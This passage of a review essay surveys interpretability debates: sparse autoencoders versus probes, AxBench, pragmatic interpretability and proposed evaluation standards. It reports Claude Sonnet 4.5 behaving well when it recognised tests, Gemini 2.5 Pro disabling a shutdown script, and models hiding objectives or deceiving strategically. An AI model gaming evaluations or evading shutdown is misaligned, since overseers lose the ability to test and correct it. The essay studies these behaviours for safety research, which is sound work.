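A model can also be a black box because its owner keeps it secret. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) gives the example of the 2018 California wildfires, when Google replaced the US Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model. According to the paper, high-stakes decisions probably never need a black box.

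That doubt is more reasonable for a credit score based on a dozen facts than for a language model. Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, prefer interpretable models where they are feasible but say that large language models have no known interpretable design. Language models with built-in concepts are partly interpretable, although a concept's value can carry information that its name doesn't reveal.

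### Explanations that nobody acts on

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explanations rarely influence real work because researchers invent methods before deciding what the methods are for. Of the 617 papers in their survey, 77% proposed a new method and only 11% included a user study. One of their examples is a saliency map that correctly highlights a lesion the radiologist has already found. The map may be faithful, but it doesn't help the radiologist diagnose the lesion or decide what to do next.

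Srinivas (2026) traces *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* to a 2023 workshop that some of the paper's authors organised on practical uses of explainable AI. They asked specifically for papers on applications but received surprisingly few. Srinivas's favourite described an improvement to solar cell manufacturing.

Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, of whom 44.1% said explanations had helped them significantly and another 32.4% said moderately. These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that explanations rarely matter. But Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that satisfied users may have been more likely to respond, and that earlier research found people enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. Of the respondents, 44.1% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and only 11.8%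 had run a user study. The survey shows that people who use these methods tend to like them, but it does not measure how often the methods improve anyone's work.

Their proposed remedy is to test automated measures against people's performance. For instance, researchers who want to use an explanation's stability as a sign of quality should first show that people do a particular task better with more stable explanations.

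One objection is that deep learning also advanced through trial and error long before anyone had a theory of it. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning researchers could see accuracy improving on shared benchmarks, whereas explainable AI has no comparable sign of progress. They mainly criticize methods intended to help someone, and exempt research on model internals aimed at scientific understanding.

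### Why Google DeepMind's team changed direction

Nanda had been one of the best-known advocates of recovering the algorithms that networks run, but by September 2025 had told 80,000 Hours that the most ambitious version of this project was probably dead, as Wiblin reported. That December, Nanda, Smith and the rest of their team announced that they had moved to what they called pragmatic interpretability.

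Under this approach, a project begins with a real goal, such as stopping future models from recognising when someone is testing them. Researchers then choose a proxy task, a measurable version of the problem that they can study on current models. They try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning or training a probe, and develop something more complicated only if those fail.

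*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) takes its main example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, largely because it had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic took the difference in activations between prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted this direction from the model's activations. This partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, and the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better, although many had expected them to provide cleaner directions.

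This was a practical success, but the 8% needs careful interpretation because the subtracted direction might itself have contained something related to misbehaviour. If so, the intervention could have caused what it seemed to reveal. Smith and Nanda's team doubted this but called it an important possibility to check. They also described the work as using a model's internals to control it rather than to understand it.

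In another case, the team explained a model's behaviour well enough to predict what would change it, without looking inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When the team stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

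### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

The team had been growing disappointed with sparse autoencoders for some time. It had spent much of 2024 trying to make them rebuild activations more accurately from fewer entries, without knowing how accurate they had to be for any particular use. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the results of testing them on a more practical task, detecting requests for harmful help.

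They trained probes on harmful and harmless prompts, some containing jailbreaks (text designed to get around a model's refusals). They then tested the probes on other datasets and on jailbreaks absent from the training data. They expected a probe that used only a few readable dictionary entries not to rely on accidental patterns in the training data, and so to classify new prompts more accurately.

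The opposite happened. A plain linear probe scored 0.999 on the new prompts. The score is the chance that a probe rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. No single dictionary entry could fit the training data. Probes that combined several entries came close to the plain probe on familiar kinds of prompt but did worse on new ones. Part of the problem was that the dictionary had lost information, since a linear probe trained on activations rebuilt from the dictionary also did slightly worse.

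The dictionary did help in one way, by revealing an accidental difference between the two sets of training prompts. An entry for question marks separated the sets because only the harmless one contained questions. The team removed this and other such differences before the comparison, which probably helped the plain probe as well.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test on 113 datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They simulated a practitioner who tries several kinds of probe and keeps whichever does best on validation data, then added probes based on sparse autoencoders to the options. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose the new probes for 14 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. The new probes brought no meaningful improvement when training examples were scarce or unbalanced. In direct comparisons, plain probes did better on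 average when some labels were wrong or the test prompts differed from the training prompts.

The researchers could also find faults in the datasets without a sparse autoencoder. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the project, says that they had wanted sparse autoencoders to outperform other methods, but that promising results kept disappearing once they found a strong enough baseline.

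Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both studies, so the two are not fully independent. But a team at Stanford reached a similar conclusion in a different way.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting whether a text contains a given concept and for steering, which means making a model bring the concept into its answers, usually by changing its activations. It used two versions of Google's Gemma 2 and sets of 500 concepts taken from the labels of existing sparse autoencoders.

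For steering, a judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and being fluent (f). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer with a zero on any of the three scores zero overall, so a fluent reply that ignores the concept earns nothing.

| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
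| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the team's own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. The toy network's two directions for "not" show how this can happen. They detect the word equally well, but adding the maximum-margin direction, (0, 0, 1), to the activations for "good" leaves the score at 1, while adding the difference of means, (−0.5, 0.5, 1), lowers it to 0.

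When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick the dictionary entry that best detected each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157.

AxBench acknowledged that its poor results were partly due to automatic labelling, which tends to describe single words and miss more abstract ideas. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) followed up by matching dictionary entries to the topic tags that users gave their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. On several of these sites, the matched entries steered the larger Gemma model about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Choosing entries only by when they were active worked nearly as well as also checking their effect on the output, which suggests that a good description of when an entry is active is often a fair guide to what it does.

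The result counters the claim that sparse autoencoders can hardly steer at all. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches for each site, so they showed that some dictionary entries work well, not that a dictionary will have an entry for whatever concept a user needs. Prompting still outperformed the autoencoders, though they considered that comparison somewhat unfair because developers train these models to follow prompts.

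AxBench is also limited as evidence against interpretability because its steering test measures control. A prompt can make a model talk about baseball without revealing anything about how the model represents baseball, so a true explanation could score worse than a prompt. The poor scores count most against people who had promised that dictionaries would provide better control.

### When does success on a proxy carry over?

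The most serious objection to the pragmatic approach is that a good score on a proxy task doesn't show when the method will keep working. Smith and Nanda's team themselves gave the example of a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss a model that deceives people strategically. To predict which lies it will catch, researchers have to know what it responds to, and that requires some of the understanding that the score was meant to replace.

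The monitor that reads h3 in the toy network has the same weakness, because only someone who knows that the output doesn't depend on h3 would foresee that an engineer might delete h3.

The team responds by continuing to look for ways that success on the proxy task could fail to reflect progress toward the goal, and by testing on different data. It also argues that a proxy task can measure understanding directly. In one such task, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective, and other researchers who hadn't been told the objective tried to find it. The researchers also had a dataset that included some obviously suspicious training documents, so searching it well could help them find the objective. A proxy task can even be as simple as predicting that an intervention will have a particular effect.

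This answer makes the disagreement smaller than it first appears, since Olah and colleagues also wanted explanations that predict the effects of interventions. The two sides still disagree about which predictions are worth the effort. The pragmatic team wants predictions that bear on a safety problem, and it distrusts work on toy models and on small language models such as GPT-2, where many of the best-known circuits come from.

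One commenter on the announcement objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their work would change the world, and certainly not within ten years. Smith and Nanda's team agreed that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thought too many already did. It recommended checking after about two weeks whether a line of research had produced anything testable. The history of science supports the commenter's view that important discoveries can look useless at first, but it doesn't help anyone decide which of today's useless-looking projects to fund.

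Lindsey's team works somewhere in between. According to the announcement, the team explores a puzzling behaviour freely and uses objective tasks mainly as a final check.

### Are large models too complex to explain?

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott criticized mechanistic interpretability more broadly in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They compared large models to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by tracking every molecule. They thought it unlikely that anyone could reduce a model's behaviour to a paragraph when its weights can take up terabytes. If that were possible, they argued, developers could presumably have built a much smaller model. They also argued that a summary would leave out the rare cases, where many of the dangers lie.

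Length is less of a problem than it seems, because few people need a paragraph that covers the whole model. The account of how a model gets from Dallas to Texas to Austin is short because it answers one question. Rare cases are a more serious problem, since a short account of typical behaviour may be wrong in the unusual situations that worry safety researchers.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also listed methods that had disappointed. In one study, researchers at Google DeepMind spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model involved in a single task, and those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. The article's alternative is representation engineering, an approach Hendrycks helped develop that studies patterns across many neurons. Yet one of its basic methods, linear artificial tomography, scored 0.712 for detection and 0.127 for steering on AxBench, about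 as poorly as sparse autoencoders. AxBench did not test the safety applications the article cites, such as making models forget dangerous knowledge, but its results give no general reason to prefer representation engineering.

Potts, who also co-wrote AxBench, had replied to sceptics in August 2025. He told those who think networks are too complex that people built them and can inspect them completely, so they should be easier to study than living things, and biologists have not given up on those. For sceptics who see no practical benefit, he listed improvements that came from analysis. For example, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used an attribution method to design a better image classifier in 2013, and the discovery of induction heads led to better versions of another type of language model.

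These are real successes, though the list is longer because Potts counts informal study of how networks behave as interpretability. He was more critical about safety, where he had no successes to report. When GPT-4o began flattering its users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed the problem by changing its training and system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used circuit analysis to find the cause. Potts wrote that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely mainly on adversarial testing in the short term and invest in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail.

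The tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 soon came close to that case. Behavioural tests had stopped working because the model recognised that it was being tested, and researchers partly fixed them by changing its activations. This required access to the model's internals, but not reverse-engineering an algorithm.

### What would change their minds

The pragmatic team has been the most explicit about which methods it would accept. It would welcome any method, including full reverse engineering, that verifiably succeeded on an important proxy task after simpler methods had failed. Smith and colleagues said they might return to sparse autoencoders if someone made significant progress on the method's main flaws. The 2026 steering results don't meet the team's standard because prompting still worked better. There would be reason to doubt the pragmatic approach if methods that had done best on proxy tasks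 regularly failed on later models while predictions based on known mechanisms remained accurate.

Moshkovitz and colleagues' position would be harder to defend if methods that nobody had properly defined led to clear, measurable progress, as happened in deep learning. Rudin's position would be weaker if determined attempts to build an interpretable model for some high-stakes decision kept producing less accurate models. If an automated measure reliably predicted how well people did on many different tasks, researchers would have much less reason to test every explanation on people.

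The belief that understanding will eventually be useful has no deadline, so it is harder to say what would refute it. Potts said what would have convinced him that interpretability helps with safety, but not what would convince him that it never will. He also reminded discouraged colleagues that people had considered number theory irrelevant until modern encryption used it.

Researchers could set their own deadline for showing that understanding a model is useful. They could use a circuit to predict what the model will do in unusual situations, and compare those predictions with ones made by people who have only tested its outputs. If the circuit-based predictions were consistently less accurate even as researchers explained more of the model, it would be hard to keep claiming that understanding leads to usefulness. People who want to know how the model works for its own sake would still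 have no reason to stop.

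## What a shared evaluation vocabulary would have to include

People who want different things from explanations could still report their results in the same terms. At present, even technical words such as "complete" can mislead them, because different groups define them differently. In attribution work, a set of scores is complete if it adds up to the change in the output. Wang and colleagues called a circuit complete if it still behaves like the full model after the same parts are removed from both. In the survey by Barez and colleagues, completeness is how much of a behaviour the identified components account for. Two communities can therefore disagree about whether an explanation is complete without disagreeing about the model.

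Several groups proposed common standards in 2025 and 2026. They started from different problems, so each proposal covers something that the others leave out.

### Three levels of causal question

In February 2026, Joshi and colleagues turned to causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect. They sorted interpretability questions into three levels, following a hierarchy devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their main example is a model that refuses some requests and complies with others:

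| Level | Question | Claim the evidence permits | Claim it does not permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do a layer's activations predict whether the model refuses? | Refusal can be read from this layer | This layer represents or computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does replacing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the conditions tested | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold for new jailbreaks |
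| Counterfactual | For one prompt that got a harmful answer, what change to the activations would have caused a refusal? | On this run, that change would have caused a refusal | The same change would work on other prompts |

If h is the layer's activations, the first two levels ask whether these inequalities hold:

association: p(refusal | h) ≠ p(refusal)

intervention: p(refusal | do(h := h̃)) ≠ p(refusal)

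The "do" means that researchers set the activations to h̃ themselves, instead of waiting for an input that produces them.

The toy sentiment network shows why the difference matters. If the four texts are equally likely, the average score is −0.5 when h3 is 1 and 0.5 when h3 is 0, so h3 predicts the score. But if someone sets h3 to 1 for every text, the average over all four texts stays at 0. The word "not" affects both h3 and the score, so they vary together although neither affects the other.

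Joshi and colleagues also ask researchers to state an estimand, an intervention class and an equivalence class. The estimand is the exact quantity that would answer the question, such as the change in the refusal rate when someone replaces a layer's activations. The intervention class is the set of changes needed to estimate it. The equivalence class contains all the explanations that fit the evidence equally well. How small this class has to be depends on the task. To sort prompts into two groups, researchers only need to know the representation up to any change that keeps the groups linearly separable. To edit individual facts, they need to identify individual elements of the representation.

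The counterfactual level is harder to apply. Joshi and colleagues argue that a claim about what would have happened on one run requires a model of everything else that determined that run, which ordinary patching does not supply. This is a serious obstacle in medicine, because nobody can give the same patient both the drug and the placebo in identical circumstances. But anyone with a network's weights can rerun the same input with one activation changed. For "not good", setting h2 to 0 shows that the score would have been 0. The same difficulty arises for networks when a claim concerns something less definite than an activation, such as what a model would have written if it had not recognised a threat. Joshi and colleagues leave open the question of when patching gives the same answer as a true counterfactual.

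Joshi and colleagues also examined how often papers claim too much. A language model classified 186 claims from 50 papers, with some human checking. In 53.5% of the claims it could score, the wording could suggest a higher level than the method supported. The average was 64% for papers on circuit discovery and 35% for applied work. They stress that this measures how readers might interpret the wording, not whether the findings are wrong. The overall rate also varied by model, from 34% to 66% across seven models given the same instructions.

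Part of the difficulty is that the classification depends on verbs. Joshi and colleagues' study instructions put "encodes" at the counterfactual level, but their checklist for other researchers treats "X encodes Y" as a claim about association. The two documents also classify interchange interventions differently, one as interventions and the other as counterfactual evidence. A shared vocabulary would work better if it classified claims by what researchers did and measured, not by the verbs they used.

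### Criteria from the philosophy of science

Lee and colleagues (May 2026) want interpretability to help evaluate models, for example by revealing a faulty mechanism behind a correct answer. They argue that its claims must then be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Their ratings of four kinds of method are as follows:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
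| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Lee and colleagues illustrate the need for these criteria with a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish as the masculine "el doctor". Suppose that every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, and that one neuron determines the masculine form. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would suggest a bias, or to men, which would not. Researchers cannot tell which by testing sentences like those in the training data. They need sentences about men who are not doctors or doctors who are not men. Researchers who report what a neuron means should therefore say which inputs they tried.

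The table is less convincing because it rates methods on falsifiability, which is a property of claims. In the table, attention fails all three criteria, yet Jain and Wallace tested a claim about attention by looking for different attention weights that gave the same prediction. A vague claim about a circuit would be harder to refute than the claim they tested. The table also has no row for circuits or saliency maps.

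Testable claims can still conflict. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) begins with two teams, Chughtai et al. and Stander et al., who studied the same algorithmic task. Both teams' explanations of the same model seemed valid, but their mechanisms were inconsistent. To choose between such explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true.

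They consider three virtues most important for this choice. One is simplicity. Another is fruitfulness, which means fitting data that nobody had when they proposed the explanation. The third is being hard to vary. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small edit to it would increase

log P(data | E) − k(E)

where k(E) is a measure of its complexity. Someone who rescues a failed explanation by adding an exception improves the first term but pays for it in the second.

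By these standards, circuits do well on accuracy and falsifiability but badly on unification, because researchers usually explain each behaviour separately, without general laws or shared building blocks. Sparse autoencoders may be too easy to vary, since researchers can keep enlarging the dictionary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi favour compact proofs, which use an explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for the model. A better explanation allows a shorter proof or a higher minimum. For the toy network, checking all four texts is a perfect proof, though it requires no understanding and would be infeasible for a language model. Nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger models.

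Unlike the causal hierarchy, the virtues give a reason to prefer one of several explanations that fit. But they depend on what counts as data. The sign-flipping rule for the toy network is simpler than the account with two detectors, and both fit all four scores. If the data contain only the scores, simplicity favours the rule, even though patching h3 counts against it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also acknowledge that the field has no agreed measure of simplicity. A measure could use the number of parts in an explanation, the length of its description or the length of the shortest program that generates it, and these can rank explanations differently.

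### Common techniques and common tests

Zhang and colleagues look for common ground in the methods instead. They compare attribution to inputs, to training examples and to internal components, and find the same techniques in all three: removing or altering something, calculating gradients, and fitting a simpler linear model. For example, researchers can delete a word, retrain a model without one training example, or ablate an attention head, and then measure what changes.

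The toy network's score for "not good" has Shapley values of 0 for "good" and −1 for "not". The same method can divide the score among the hidden units, with missing units set to zero, which gives 0 to h1, −1 to h2 and 0 to h3. These results are compatible because the first set measures the contribution of each word and the second measures that of each hidden unit. A reader told only the name of the method would not know whether the values were for words or hidden units.

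This account does not cover probes, and readers cannot tell from a shared technique which question a score answers. Zhang and colleagues also describe a reason to keep the fields separate. Researchers who attribute outputs to inputs may want to compare their methods with models that are interpretable by design, while those who study components may want to compare theirs with pruning, which removes unnecessary parts of a network. A shared vocabulary should therefore require a baseline, but not the same one for everyone.

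The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues introduced in 2025, provides standard tasks for assessing circuits and the causal variables that researchers claim to have found in a model. When two methods explain the same behaviour on the same inputs, a difference in their scores can't be due to one team choosing an easier case. Good scores still don't show that either method will work on another behaviour.

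The November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues has the widest scope of these proposals. It recommends evaluating every method on five dimensions:

- Attribution faithfulness is how well importance scores match the measured effects of interventions.
- Completeness is how much of the behaviour the identified components account for.
- Stability is whether the findings survive changes in random seeds, settings and the wording of inputs.
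- Causal validity is whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour.
- Human interpretability is whether people can predict or repair the model better with the explanation than without it.

For a set of components S, two of the measures of causal validity are

necessity = 1 − (performance without S / performance of the full model)

sufficiency = performance with only S / performance of the full model

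In this vocabulary, the 87% that Wang and colleagues reported as faithfulness is a measure of sufficiency, which falls under causal validity rather than attribution faithfulness. The three name mover heads have a necessity of only 0.05 because backup heads compensate when they are ablated.

These formulas don't specify what replaces the components that researchers remove, and that choice can change the sufficiency of h2 for "not good" from 1 to 0. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are not the only correct ones and call the framework a starting point. The framework requires more kinds of evidence than the other proposals do, but a reader still needs to know how each number was produced.

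### A record that any claim could carry

The checklist by Joshi and colleagues comes closest to supplying those details. It asks for the estimand, the level of the evidence and of the claim, the alternatives that remain, the variations tested and the range of cases to which the claim applies. The following record keeps most of that and adds the units, the baseline and the user:

- **Subject:** the behaviour or property that the claim explains.
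- **Inputs:** the cases on which researchers tested it.
- **Units:** the words, neurons, heads, directions or concepts in which the explanation is written.
- **Quantity:** what researchers measured, with the result and how much it varied.
- **Interventions:** what they changed, and what they put in its place.
- **Baseline:** the simpler or random alternative that the result beat.
- **Rivals:** the competing explanations that the evidence excludes, and any that are known to remain.
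- **Use:** who is supposed to do what with the explanation.

Here is the record for a linear probe on the toy network's hidden layer, for the circuit made of h1 and h2, and for the circuit by Wang and colleagues:

| Entry | Probe for "not" | Toy circuit | Indirect-object circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether the hidden layer holds information about "not" | How the network produces its scores | How GPT-2 small prefers "Mary" to "John" |
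| Inputs | All four texts | All four texts | Sentences with two names, one of them repeated |
| Units | Activations of the hidden units | h1, h2 and their connections | 26 attention heads in seven classes |
| Quantity | Accuracy: 100% | Scores reproduced: four of four | Logit difference kept: 87%. Largest gap after removing the same heads from circuit and model: 3.09, out of an original 3.56 |
| Interventions | None | Any value for h3; zero for h1 or h2 | Average activations for heads outside the circuit; path patching to find the heads |
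| Baseline | Beats guessing (50%) and a probe on h1 and h2 (75%), but not random labels | Beats h1 alone and h2 alone (three of four each) | Name movers copy names far better than an average head, but the whole circuit is about as faithful as a simpler one |
| Rivals | Excludes a layer without this information; leaves open whether the network uses it | Excludes a sign stored in h3; a non-linear recoding can still rescue the sign-flipping rule | Excludes S-inhibition heads that mainly pass on the name itself; leaves the role of other layers open |
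| Use | Someone who monitors texts for "not" | An engineer who wants to know what removing a unit will do | Researchers who want to predict the model's mistakes |

The baseline entry for the indirect-object circuit is more informative than the headline figure of 87%. A simpler circuit did about as well, so that figure is not a reason to believe all 26 heads belong in the circuit. The evidence for the backup heads came from a different experiment.

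### Which disagreements would disappear

The probe finds information about "not" in h3, while the circuit omits h3. Readers can tell from the records, though not from the conclusions alone, that these results are compatible. The probe tests what information the layer holds, while the circuit describes how the network produces its scores. The results would conflict only if someone claimed that the probe had found a unit the network uses. That claim would need an entry under interventions, and the probe's record has none.

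The records would also let readers see that the indirect-object circuit received different scores because Wang and colleagues replaced whole heads while Miller and colleagues replaced connections. Readers would still have to decide which experiment fits the claim that the circuit is "faithful", but they would no longer have to wonder who measured wrongly.

Other disagreements would remain. Both sides can accept the gap of 3.09 and still differ on whether the circuit is good enough. It may satisfy someone who wants to know how the intact model usually picks a name, but it should not satisfy someone who plans to remove heads, because the gap shows that the circuit can respond very differently from the model. It is also unclear from the record what the odd mixtures of heads behind this gap are doing.

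The dispute over the sign-flipping rule is different because the rule's success depends on how freely researchers may recode the activations. They can record which recodings they allowed, but that wouldn't settle which ones they should have allowed. For the two inconsistent mechanisms, identical entries for subject, inputs and units would make the conflict plain. The next step would be to run an intervention that should produce different results under the two mechanisms.

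### Objections to a common record

A shared vocabulary would not give people shared aims. A rejected bank customer and a circuit researcher could both fill in the record correctly and still find each other's explanations useless. The entry for use does not settle whose aim matters more, but it helps stop people from judging an explanation by a purpose it was never meant to serve. Of the practitioners Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 58.8% wanted to understand patterns in their data and 52.9% wanted to debug a model. A pattern can be real in the data even if the model ignores it, so an explanation that serves the first purpose may mislead someone with the second.

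Causal language might also favour circuit researchers, whose methods already consist of interventions. Saliency researchers can fairly complain that Joshi and colleagues place the effect of deleting a word from one input at the level of association, but count changing a prompt as an intervention. A researcher who deletes "good" from "not good" changes the input and measures the result, so by Joshi and colleagues' own definition this should be an intervention too. The record avoids this problem because researchers use it to describe the change instead of ranking it.

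But their pilot study gives little support to the idea that causal standards favor circuit work. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest rate of wording that went beyond the evidence. One of the two papers that Joshi and colleagues cited as examples of careful language was about probes for monitoring Gemini, and it mostly claims that the probes predict misuse. Tests on people can also be described in causal terms, because researchers who give an explanation to one group and withhold it from another are intervening on the readers instead of on the model.

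In practice, researchers cannot yet complete every entry. Nobody can list all the rival explanations for a large language model, for example. Barez and colleagues warn that evaluating all five of their dimensions may take too many resources in large studies, and user studies are slow and expensive. If journals insisted on complete records, they would exclude useful exploratory work or encourage people to invent answers, so "not tested" has to be an acceptable entry. Readers would then learn what went untested, which they often can't tell now. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 23.5% of respondents said they had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it.

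Finally, any fixed score can tempt people to improve the score instead of the explanation, much as blurring saliency maps improved their ROAR results. The record should therefore have no total, and a strong entry in one row should not make up for a missing one in another. Even without a total, a researcher who wanted to promote h2 as the whole explanation of "not good" could set h1 to zero, report 100% and never try another value.

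Psychology faced a similar problem when many of its published results turned out to be false positives. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes, its reforms included preregistration, in which researchers commit to a hypothesis and an analysis before they collect the data. Interpretability researchers could commit in advance to the subject, inputs, units, quantity and interventions. They would need to do this for claims that others intend to rely on, but not for exploratory work. Once the researchers had committed to an explanation, someone outside the team could choose further interventions to test it. For the claim about h2, a single test with h1 at its value from "good" would expose the problem.
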